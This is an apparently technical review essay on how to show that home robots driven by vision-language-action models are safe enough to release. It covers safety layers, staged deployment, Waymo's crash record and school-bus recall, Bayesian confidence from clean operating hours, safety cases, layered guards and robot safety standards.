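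A Simplex backup can actively control the machine instead of stopping it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system whose backup rolls the plane and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. The backup in the pendulum experiment keeps balancing. A humanoid's backup could step back, put down what the robot is holding and kneel. Engineers would then have to verify a balancing controller for a whole body, which is much harder than verifying a brake, and the controller would not help if the battery failed. For a home robot that only needs to clear tables, a wheeled base makes more sense.

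Safety also depends on what the robot is holding. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards it. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot mid-movement with the pan still in its gripper. They propose that the robot keep a larger distance from the child (such as 1 metre instead of 0.3), slow down, and set the pan down farther away.

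### Separate layers or safer training

Kim and colleagues use this example to argue that robots with large models need separate safety modules. They propose one gate that checks plans for harmful meaning and another that limits physical movements, neither of which the large model could bypass. They accept that training a model to behave safely improves its typical behaviour, but object that with training alone, nothing outside the model would block a dangerous movement in an unfamiliar situation. Training data also rarely contain catastrophic accidents. Hu and colleagues add that training usually treats safety as one goal to trade off against others, whereas a barrier treats it as a fixed limit.

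For collisions, the case for a separate layer is strong. Engineers can test the layer by itself, and its behaviour doesn't depend on how the VLA learned to clear tables. Training still matters, because a robot whose layer constantly corrects it may get little done. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with the barrier. This may be partly because the VLA commits to ten movements at a time and doesn't receive the corrections until it plans again. Training the VLA to avoid obstacles on its own would leave the barrier less to correct.

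For harms that depend on meaning, there is better evidence for training than for any layer with a proof. Refusal training nearly eliminated the dangerous tasks in HazardArena, though only in scenes much like the training ones. A barrier can enforce some semantic rules once another component has translated them into distances. Accounting for a hot pan only means replacing 0.2 with 1.0 in the barrier inequality, but some component first has to recognise that the pan is hot. Today that would probably be another large model, which could make the same mistake as the model it supervises, as Kim and colleagues concede. If both models missed that the pan was hot, the barrier would still let the arm carry it while keeping the arm only 0.3 metres from the child.

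## Records from limited and full deployment

If neither the VLA nor the model that supervises it recognises a hot pan, the engineers may not find out until the robot is working in someone's kitchen. They can limit the harm by releasing the robot in stages, first where it can't reach anyone, then with a trained person watching, and only later in ordinary homes. The record from each stage helps them decide whether to start the next.

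A plan for the table-clearing robot might look like this (the hours are only an illustration):

| Stage | Who is within reach | Move on after | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced test kitchen | Nobody, only dummy hands | 2,000 hours in which the arm never hits a dummy | The arm hits a dummy |
| Supervised homes | Adults, with an operator at a stop button | 10,000 hours without a dangerous failure | The operator has to prevent an injury |
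| A few hundred homes, slow arm | The whole household | 10,000 more hours without a dangerous failure | Anyone gets hurt, or nearly |
| General sale | Anyone | | A new kind of dangerous failure appears |

The engineers should write down these conditions before the first stage begins, because a company with orders to fill may be tempted to discount a failure.

Supervision also makes the record harder to interpret, because an operator's stops, like a monitor's, may or may not have prevented an injury. Companies that test driverless cars count how often the human driver takes over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept trends in such counts for planning but argue against basing safety claims on them. The count may fall because drivers come to trust the car and intervene less often, even if the car hasn't improved.

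### Humanoids behind barriers

Agility Robotics, an American company, is moving its humanoid robot Digit from fenced to unfenced work. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit works at nine customer sites and has logged more than 65,000 hours. Earlier models had to stay behind physical barriers. The company designed Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026, to work near people without barriers. It has extra sensors for detecting people, and it stops or sits down to avoid a collision.

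Even if nobody was hurt in those 65,000 hours, the $3/t$ bound for physical trials would still allow about one injury every 22,000 hours. In a million homes that each used the robot for an hour a day, that would be about 46 injuries a day. The barriers also kept the robots away from people during those hours. A robot behind a plexiglass wall can't hit a passer-by, however badly it detects people, so its clean record is hardly evidence that it would be safe without the wall.

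Agility's chief business officer told the reporter that the company sees industry as the path to the home. This makes sense for the hardware, because factory work can show how often a joint fails or the robot falls over. But there are no children on a factory floor, so factory work is much weaker evidence of how the robot would behave when a child reaches for a cup.

In mid-2026, makers of humanoid robots said they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids, according to Mint. The same article mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China and another that danced out of control in a restaurant. It doesn't give the number of hours humanoids had spent near people, which is needed to calculate an injury rate. A record with no serious injuries would be consistent with a rate as high as about one every 3,300 hours if the total was 10,000 hours, or about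 one every 3.3 million hours if it was 10 million. The makers may also not have heard about every injury.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars have by far the largest record of any machines that rely on image analysis around the public. Waymo's cars, which also use laser scanners and radar, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 170.7 million six months earlier. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

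| Crashes in which | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone was seriously hurt or killed | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| anyone was hurt | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| a pedestrian was hurt | 7 | 93 | −93% |

(The counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of the crashes avoided.)

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage data from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Waymo also raises human drivers' injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

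The remaining differences don't all favour Waymo. The comparison doesn't correct for unreported serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. But it leaves a crash out of the serious category until the police report has been obtained. It can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person.

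These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the data, and the method has been peer reviewed. In an independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted only crashes serious enough for a police report and found a rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. It couldn't compare other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available. The driverless-car industry therefore has the same gap in its data as humanoid makers.

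The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo recorded three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, so a rate above one per 35 million miles is unlikely at 95% confidence. The human rate is about one per 5 million. The evidence on deaths is less certain because Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries, although the total mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

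### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo's crash figures would not have revealed the fault behind its school-bus recall, because the fault caused no crashes. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it while children could still be crossing.

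NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains how this happened. The cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. The new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a waiting car as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

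Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, according to NHTSA, but that driving could not have exposed a fault introduced with new software in August. The software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks to the fault. Its cars drove roughly two million miles a week, which works out to one citation per 1.2 million miles. If those had been the only cases, a 100,000-mile trial before the release would have had about an 8% chance of including one. The true chance was higher, because not every case led to a citation. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin alone listed 19 illegal passes, one of them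 moments after a student had crossed.

The district reported five more illegal school bus passes in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

Another case, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

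### What carries over to a home robot

The January case is relevant to robots with language models because developers want these robots to ask a person when they are unsure. A person who answers remotely, seeing only part of the scene, can turn a correct stop into a dangerous movement. Tests of the robot alone wouldn't reveal this. The update is also relevant because a change to one part of a home robot could trigger a harmful response from another part that engineers hadn't touched.

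Waymo's low injury rate can't be applied to home robots, because its cars do one job on mapped streets with traffic laws, whereas an owner can ask a home robot for almost anything. Police also don't record how often people hurt someone while clearing a table, so a robot maker would have to collect that data before comparing its robot with people.

A record like this would be harder to keep for home robots. Cameras on the Austin bus filmed the January case, and Waymo has to report any crash in which someone claims an injury. If a home robot swings a cup of cleaning fluid past a child's face and nothing spills, probably nobody will report it. Waymo also owns every affected car and could update them all in less than two weeks. Some of the robots a company has sold may be offline, or their owners may have fitted different grippers.

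### From clean hours to a claim about the next period

A robot company will have a much shorter operating record than Waymo, so it needs to know how much confidence a short record without failures can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to work this out. Bayesian inference starts with a degree of confidence based on earlier evidence, called a prior, and updates it as new evidence arrives. Usually an engineer must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. In the conservative version, the engineer supplies only one or two such figures and assumes the worst about everything else.

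In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) used a formula that Strigini and Povyakalo had published in 2013 to analyse staged release. Suppose proofs and tests make engineers 67% confident that a robot has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure, and the robots then work for 10,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The formula can be used to assess how likely they are to work for another 10,000 hours without one.

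Imagine 1,000 robot designs that all deserve the same 67% confidence:

1. About 670 have no dangerous fault and will never fail dangerously.
2. The other 330 have a fault. In the worst case, each has a 45% chance of getting through the first 10,000 hours anyway, so about 149 do.
3. This leaves 819 designs with a clean record.
4. In the next 10,000 hours, the 670 stay clean, and so do 45% of the 149, or about 67. That makes 737 out of 819, which is 90%.

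The 45% is the worst case because it makes the final result as low as possible. If faulty designs failed more often, the first period would have exposed more of them. If they failed less often, more of them would get through the second period too. In symbols, with $P$ for the prior confidence and $u$ for a faulty design's chance of surviving the first period, the method finds the lowest value of

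$$\frac{P + (1-P)\,u^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,u},$$

where $k$ is the length of the next period divided by the length of the clean one. In the example, $P = 0.67$ and $k = 1$.

By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no prior opinion would have given only even odds of another 10,000 clean hours. The prior confidence raises this to 90%, but it can't support claims about much longer periods unless it is itself nearly as high as the confidence that the engineers want to reach. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence it takes to be 90% sure of a clean next period:

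| Next period, compared with the clean one | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 26% |
| Half as long | 52% |
| Equally long | 67% |
| 5 times as long | 84% |
| 100 times as long | 89% |

Each claim covers a period measured in hours of operation, which accumulate faster as the fleet grows. If a company has added robots at a constant rate for a year and continues to do so, the fleet will operate for as many hours again in about five months. The company should therefore expand slowly enough to have time to react before the period runs out.

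### Is the prior confidence justified?

Nobody could credibly claim 67% confidence that a VLA has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues consider such a claim plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled surroundings, such as a mine or a factory, but not for cars on public roads. For more complex systems, they replace "no fault" with a failure rate below some very low figure, which works if the next period of operation is short enough that a failure at that rate is very unlikely. An engineer might defend the 67% figure for a safety layer that only stops the arm near people, but that claim would cover only collisions, and a hazard like the cup of cleaning fluid would need separate evidence.

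Strigini (2025) gives a simple example of how much a little doubt matters. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then

$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}.$$

Almost all of the risk comes from the doubt, so a more precise proof would hardly lower it, whereas operation without failures under close supervision does. The mathematics comes from *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). Ten per cent is not an unreasonable amount of doubt for a new type of machine. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which thorough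 assessments before use turned out to be badly wrong.

A single dangerous failure invalidates the claim in the 67% example, because it shows that the robot has a fault. This is sensible in the early stages, when one failure is a strong warning, but any large fleet will eventually have an accident. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records with a few failures, and showed that it can shorten a test considerably when there are good reasons for confidence beforehand. For example, people who are 90% sure that a driverless car is a hundred times safer than required would need 69 million miles without a death to meet Kalra and Paddock's target, instead of 275 million.

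These results assume that runs don't affect one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for the possibility that they do, and finds that, for a system that can't be faultless, a growing clean record can eventually lower confidence in its failure rate. This is because a very long clean streak may be a sign that the runs are much alike, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

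### When the model, prompt or camera changes

The record from the last 10,000 hours is also a guide to the next 10,000 only if the two periods are similar. If the company installs a new language model, fits a different camera or rewords the prompt (the standing text that the model receives along with the owner's instruction), the old record describes a different robot from the one now in use. If the model runs on another firm's servers, the company may not control changes to it.

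Even a small change to a system, such as a reworded instruction, can have large effects. The safety standard IEC 61508 therefore accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They find this too strict because a small change rarely ruins a system, so the old record should still count as some evidence.

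How much the old version's record counts for a new version depends on how sure the engineers are that the new version is no worse. If they add an independent monitor that can only bring the robot to a safe stop, almost any accident the new robot has would have happened to the old one too, so most of the record carries over. They should be less sure after a bug fix, and even less sure after retraining a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

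Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a safety record from one setting counts in another. In their example, a driverless car with a clean winter record must now drive in summer, when there are fewer dangerous conditions. The assessors are 90% confident that summer is no worse. On these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario adds less, because winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe. The study leaves software updates to future work.

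Staged release of a home robot usually moves from easier conditions to harder ones. A kitchen with a child in it is worse than a fenced test kitchen, so the "no worse" argument doesn't apply. The 67% calculation supports adding more robots under the same conditions, but not removing the fence. To justify that, the engineers need evidence about the new danger, such as trials with dummy hands or a period of close supervision.

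After an update, repeat testing can restore part of the record:

- Rerunning the old hazard tests covers the known faults.
- Engineers can give the new model the camera images and instructions that they recorded with the old one and examine every case in which it chooses a different movement. This finds changes cheaply, but only one step at a time, because after the first different movement the recorded images no longer match what the robot would see.
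- A safety layer keeps its own record if neither the layer nor its sensors have changed, and if the new model doesn't bring it into situations it rarely met before.

None of this is enough to re-establish a claim about very rare failures after an update, which requires new hours of operation. Supporting a claim of one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours without a dangerous failure. If the company updates its robots every month and each works for an hour a day, it would need 100,000 robots to collect those hours between updates. A company with a smaller fleet has to update less often or rely on the argument that each version is no worse than the last.

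### Who bears the risk

During each of those hours in a home, the robot could also hurt someone who may not have agreed to the risk, such as a child visiting the owner. The children in Austin had no say in whether driverless cars passed their bus. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo would have driven somewhat fewer miles, but children would have been kept out of the test while the company worked on the fault.

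Supporters of early release reply that some faults can only be found after release. The August update is a doubtful example, because repeating a test with a parked school bus on the new software might have revealed the fault. The remote worker's mistake is a better example, since it depended on how a tired or hurried person reads an image on an ordinary morning. Delay can also lead to deaths. If Waymo's comparison is right, human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over the same miles, and keeping the cars off the road until they were perfect would have left people exposed to that higher risk.

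This second argument is much weaker for a robot that clears tables, because people already do that job safely. The robot's benefits are mostly convenience, except for owners who can't clear a table themselves, and those benefits go to the household rather than to its visitors. So it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before children come within reach of such a robot than before a driverless car replaces a human driver.

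Strigini (2023) suggests that many people accept "safe" as meaning a low probability of accidents but are uneasy when that probability is uncertain. Staged release limits how many people are exposed while the uncertainty is high, although it doesn't remove it, and the company can state the risk of each stage in advance. In the example with 67% prior confidence, that risk is up to a 10% chance of at least one dangerous failure in the fleet during the next 10,000 hours. Most families would probably accept this if the failure meant a cut finger, but not if a child could get cleaning fluid in their eyes.

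## Safety cases and standards: combining the evidence into one argument

Before a company can state the risk of each stage, it has to combine its proofs, trials, hazard tests and operating records. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the arm stops before it hits a detected hand". Evidence is a test result, a proof or another record that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for instance why braking tests with an empty gripper also apply to an arm holding a plate.

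Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used notation for these trees. The main claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. One claim below it is that the engineers have dealt with every hazard they identified, and another is that they developed the software with enough rigour for the dangers involved. The tree also records the assumption that "All hazards have been identified". This assumption may be reasonable for a controller with one job, but it is the hardest part of the case to justify for a robot that handles whatever people leave on a table.

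### A short case for the table-clearing robot

Suppose the company's main claim is that version 4 of the robot causes at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 table-clearing tasks in homes with children. The case might then look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before it hits any hand that the sensors detect | Proof of the safety layer, measured braking distances | Well, while the arm and sensors match the proof's assumptions |
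| The sensors detect a reaching hand in time | 1,500 clean trials with a dummy hand, simulated searches for difficult scenes | At most 1 failure in 500 reaches at 95% confidence, for hands like the dummy |
| The robot never gives a child anything dangerous | Hazard tests, checks on plans during operation | For the tested hazards only, with no overall failure rate |
| The list of hazards is complete | Accident reports, records from earlier stages | Unsupported |
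| Homes resemble the test scenes | Records from supervised homes | Weakly, until the robot has worked in many homes |
| The robot in the home is the one the engineers tested | Version records, repeat tests | Well, until the next update |

Combining the claims shows what the separate results don't, that collisions alone could use up the whole allowance in the main claim, leaving no room for harm from the cleaning fluid or a dropped glass. If a child reaches in during one task out of 200, the dummy-hand trials can't rule out one collision in 100,000 tasks.

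The engineers could reserve half the allowance for collisions, but they would then need about 3,000 trials without a collision instead of 1,500. The other half would have to cover every other danger, and nobody has a failure rate for those. Even if someone did, two results at 95% confidence would support the combined limit at only 90%, because either could be wrong. So the company can't support its main claim, though it could support a narrower one about collisions in homes like those in its tests.

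It could also change the robot. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists three ways to reduce risk, in order of priority: making the design itself safer, adding protective devices, and giving users information. For this robot, the first might be a gripper that can hold the rim of a plate but can't pick up a cup. The second is the safety layer. The third is a manual that tells owners not to leave cleaning fluid in cups, but this doesn't help when a visiting child who hasn't read it does so.

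### Guides for building the case

The University of York has published two guides to this work. SACE, from 2022, covers the complete autonomous system. Engineers start with the operating domain and the hazardous situations in it, work down to the requirements and the design, and also have to argue that the robot stays safe when it leaves its operating domain. AMLAS, from 2021, covers the learned parts. For a network that detects hands, its six stages would be roughly these:

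1. Define what the robot's safety requires of the detector.
2. Turn this into measurable requirements, such as detecting 998 out of 1,000 reaching hands within a tenth of a second.
3. Collect images and justify that they include small hands, long sleeves and dim light.
4. Train the network and record the choices made along the way.
5. Test it on images that played no part in the training.
6. Install it in the robot and check that it still meets the requirements there.

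Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. This process suits a detector that the robot's maker trains for the purpose. A maker that buys a VLA from another company can't complete the third and fourth stages, because it doesn't control the training and may not know what the data contained. Lee and colleagues add that suppliers sometimes change a model without notice.

SACE's requirement about leaving the operating domain is also difficult to meet. As the National Academies point out, a system that uses learned vision to recognise when it has left its domain will make mistakes in doing that too. Engineers can test it on unfamiliar objects, but they can't check before deployment whether those objects are representative of the ones it will meet later.

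UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also requires a safety case. It lists many topics the case must address but doesn't set a required number of miles or trials. This makes sense because a delivery robot and a driverless lorry need different evidence. But two companies could follow the standard with evidence of very different strength, so it matters a lot who reviews the safety case.

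Keeping a safety case up to date takes a lot of work, and Yan and colleagues automate part of it. An engineer writes a requirement in a restricted form of English, and a program translates it into a mathematical statement. Verification tools check the statement against a model of the robot's control software, and the result goes into the safety case. If the software changes, the tools can repeat the check without anyone rewriting the requirement. They tried this on four systems, including a mail-delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. For the table-clearing robot, the method could cover the logic that switches between moving and stopping, but not the VLA, which nobody can reduce to a small diagram of states.

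### Guard the model, or trust its test results?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check or guard them from outside while they run. In their view, engineers must not only test a critical system but also understand how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on. Engineers can reach this level of understanding for a simple guard, but nobody has it for a large network.

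How they can apply this depends on how much of the system is AI. Bloomfield and Rushby start with systems such as driverless cars, which contain many conventional components that engineers understand and can use to guard the neural networks. They then consider systems in which a general-purpose language model performs most of the functions and the rest is "little more than a wrapper". Developers of these systems tend to put the protections inside the model, through extra training or instructions in the prompt. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to leave gaps because the model has a huge number of rare defects.

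The table-clearing robot could be either kind of system, even with the same arm and cameras. If a language model only chooses from tested skills, and separate programs plan the movements and stop the arm, most of the robot is conventional engineering. If a VLA turns images directly into movements, and the only protection is a prompt telling it to be careful around children, the robot is a wrapper around a model. Adding a safety layer to the VLA makes the robot more like the first kind, but only in how it handles collisions.

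Lee and colleagues give the tested properties of the model a much larger role. They describe safety cases built around claims about what a model can do, such as that it can't carry out a particular harmful task. Developers support these claims by testing the model, because they discover a large network's abilities after training rather than specifying them beforehand. If there is no agreed right answer, developers can also argue that the new system is no worse than the people or machines it replaces.

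A developer can claim that a robot is unable to cause harm if its model is too weak to be dangerous, but the vision-language-action models in HazardArena completed more dangerous tasks as they improved. If a robot is able to hand a child cleaning fluid, the developer has to claim instead that it won't, and refusal training supports that claim mostly for familiar scenes.

Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument about collisions, because a guard against them needs only distances and speeds. The two sides are closer than they seem on the cup of cleaning fluid, because Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may itself need AI. They want such guards to be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". The only practical way to demonstrate this is to test the guard, so this part of their case would also rest on the tested properties of a network. However, the guard has a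 narrower job than the main model, and engineers can choose one that works differently.

### How layers combine

Suppose three layers protect a child from the cleaning fluid. The planner should refuse to hand it over, a second model checks the plan, and a third watches the camera images and can stop the arm. The child is in danger only if all three miss the problem. With $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ for a miss by each layer, the probability is

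$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2).$$

The second factor is how often the checker misses a danger that the planner has already missed. The third is how often the last layer misses a danger that both the planner and the checker have missed.

| Layers that each miss 1% of dangers | Calculation | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
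| The second and third each miss half of what reaches them | 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 in 400 |

In the second row, the three layers together still miss a quarter as many dangers as one layer alone. A clear fluid in an ordinary cup could cause this, because all three layers would mistake it for water. Each layer can still miss just 1% of dangers overall, so testing the layers separately would give the same scores in both rows.

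Engineers therefore have to test the layers together. In 10,000 dangerous test scenes, the planner would miss about 100. If the second layer missed half of those, about 50 would be left for testing the third, enough to measure its miss rate to within about 14 percentage points. Such a test would quickly disprove a combined miss rate of one in a million, but confirming that rate would take about three million dangerous scenes with none getting past all three layers.

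Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use the same rule of probability for a different arrangement. Their layers guard against different dangers, so the robot is safe only if every layer works. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the plan against the instruction and the rules, and would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The second layer compares the plan with the surroundings and blocks a room where a clinical procedure is taking place. The third controls the movements and holds the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. With $U$, $O$ and $F$ for the events that these layers work,

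$$P(\text{safe}) = P(U)\,P(O \mid U)\,P(F \mid U, O).$$

If a robot needs all three of its layers to work, and each works in 99% of tasks, the robot is safe in at least 97% of them. The figure is 97.03% if the layers fail independently, and 99% if they all fail in the same tasks, because fewer tasks then contain a failure. Shared failures therefore raise the safety figure for this arrangement, but they make a set of backups much more dangerous. A diagram of three boxes in a row could show either arrangement, so engineers have to work out which layers can prevent the same injury.

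One of the four formulas in this proposal should be corrected by subtracting the probability that all three layers fail together. As written, it starts from the 97% and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and the proposal presents the result as a minimum. If all three layers fail in the same 1% of tasks, each of the three pairs adds 1% and the formula gives 100%, although the robot is unsafe in 1% of tasks.

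Bensalem and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce shared failures. The layer that limits movement can use a model of the robot's physics that shares nothing with the language model. Using different language models in the other layers helps less, because they are trained on much of the same data and check the same plan.

A range sensor that doesn't use the cameras would give the robot a partly independent way to detect the child's hand, but no such sensor can recognise cleaning fluid in a cup. The engineers could avoid this problem by having the robot treat every cup as dangerous and keep it a metre away from children. The robot would then need to recognise only cups and children, but it couldn't bring a child a drink.

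### What standards and laws require

A safety function, such as stopping the arm when a hand is near, also has to meet standards. ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, rates the safety functions of machines from performance level a to e. Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e means fewer than one per 10 million. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 uses these levels for industrial robots.

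Engineers calculate such rates from the failure rates of parts such as relays, from whether a second channel can take over, and from how many faults the electronics can detect in themselves, so they don't have to run the robot for millions of hours. The standard also requires a disciplined process for developing the software. But a camera-based stop with perfect electronics can still miss a hand because its network misreads the image, and the calculation doesn't count these mistakes.

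TR 5469 addresses this gap. It reports that established functional safety standards don't cover AI, and that some forbid it. It then sorts AI into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I with existing standards, while class II also needs additional methods. For class III, the report knows of no adequate methods. Deep networks will probably fall into class II or III. The requirements also depend on how the robot uses the network:

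| Role of the network in the table-clearing robot | Usage level | If class II | If class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides when the arm must stop | A1 | Additional requirements | No known method |
| Only diagnoses faults in the stop system | A2 | Additional requirements | No known method |
| Helps engineers develop the stop system | B1 or B2 | Additional requirements | No known method |
| Moves the arm and affects how often it has to stop | C | Additional requirements | No known method |
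| Moves the arm but can't affect the stop function | D | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A company with a large VLA would like to be at level D, where it can rely on a conventional safety layer. Level D is also the only level at which the network may keep learning during use. But a VLA that often steers towards people makes the safety layer act more often, and the report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. To claim level D, the company would have to show that the stop works however badly the VLA behaves.

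For a network that detects people, the report describes tests on a large set of images, with the size calculated from the target failure rate and the required confidence. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, it recommends designing the system to tolerate failures over only improving the AI. The report is guidance, so a company can't be certified against it as it can against a standard with requirements.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI on its page for the first part (*Artificial intelligence*). The comment period for the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion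 in confined spaces* (2026) still listed TS 22440 as a committee draft and noted that no standard on the subject existed yet.

The standard most applicable to home robots is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots and also uses performance levels. It dates from 2014, and *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on continuous compliance, still cites that edition. The entry for its planned replacement, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), listed it as unpublished in April 2026. The replacement will cover service robots in both private and commercial use. ISO is also preparing safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, but that document, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, was only a working draft in June 2026.

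Rules about falling will take longer to reach two-legged home robots. ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that need power to keep their balance, and ZDNet Korea reports that the committee aims to publish it around May 2028. But ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* excludes household robots and refers their makers to standards such as ISO 13482. Its published summary doesn't mention learned components. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research on humanoid robots has also been slow to adopt the main safety standards.

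The European Union allows learned components to perform safety functions. Its Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials for these components. Lawyers could dispute whether a network that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving. Other EU laws cover some household appliances instead, so the maker of a home robot would first have to establish whether the regulation applies.

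The EU's AI Act doesn't ban learned safety components either. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight and tests against measures and thresholds that the developer has defined in advance. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A robot maker would also have to check which duties fall under the amended Act and which under those other laws.

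### Recording the doubts

Under most of these rules, the company that wants to sell the robot also writes the argument that it is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

A flawed safety case contributed to the deaths of all 14 people on board a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and it missed serious dangers. A robot company could likewise assume its robot is safe because it has run for many hours without an incident.

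One remedy is to make doubts part of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a method called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers record possible reasons why a claim might be false, known as defeaters, and investigate them. For the table-clearing robot, the record might include these:

| Doubt | What the engineers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The dummy hand is bigger than a toddler's | Repeated the trials with a smaller one | No collisions, doubt resolved |
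| Flour on the lens could hide a hand | Nothing yet | Open, so the claim about detection stays provisional |
| The planner and the checker both mistake clear cleaning fluid for water | Tested them together | Confirmed, so the robot needs a different safeguard |

The third entry is the most useful because it stops the company from counting the checker as an independent layer. A record with no open or confirmed doubts probably means that nobody looked very hard for them.

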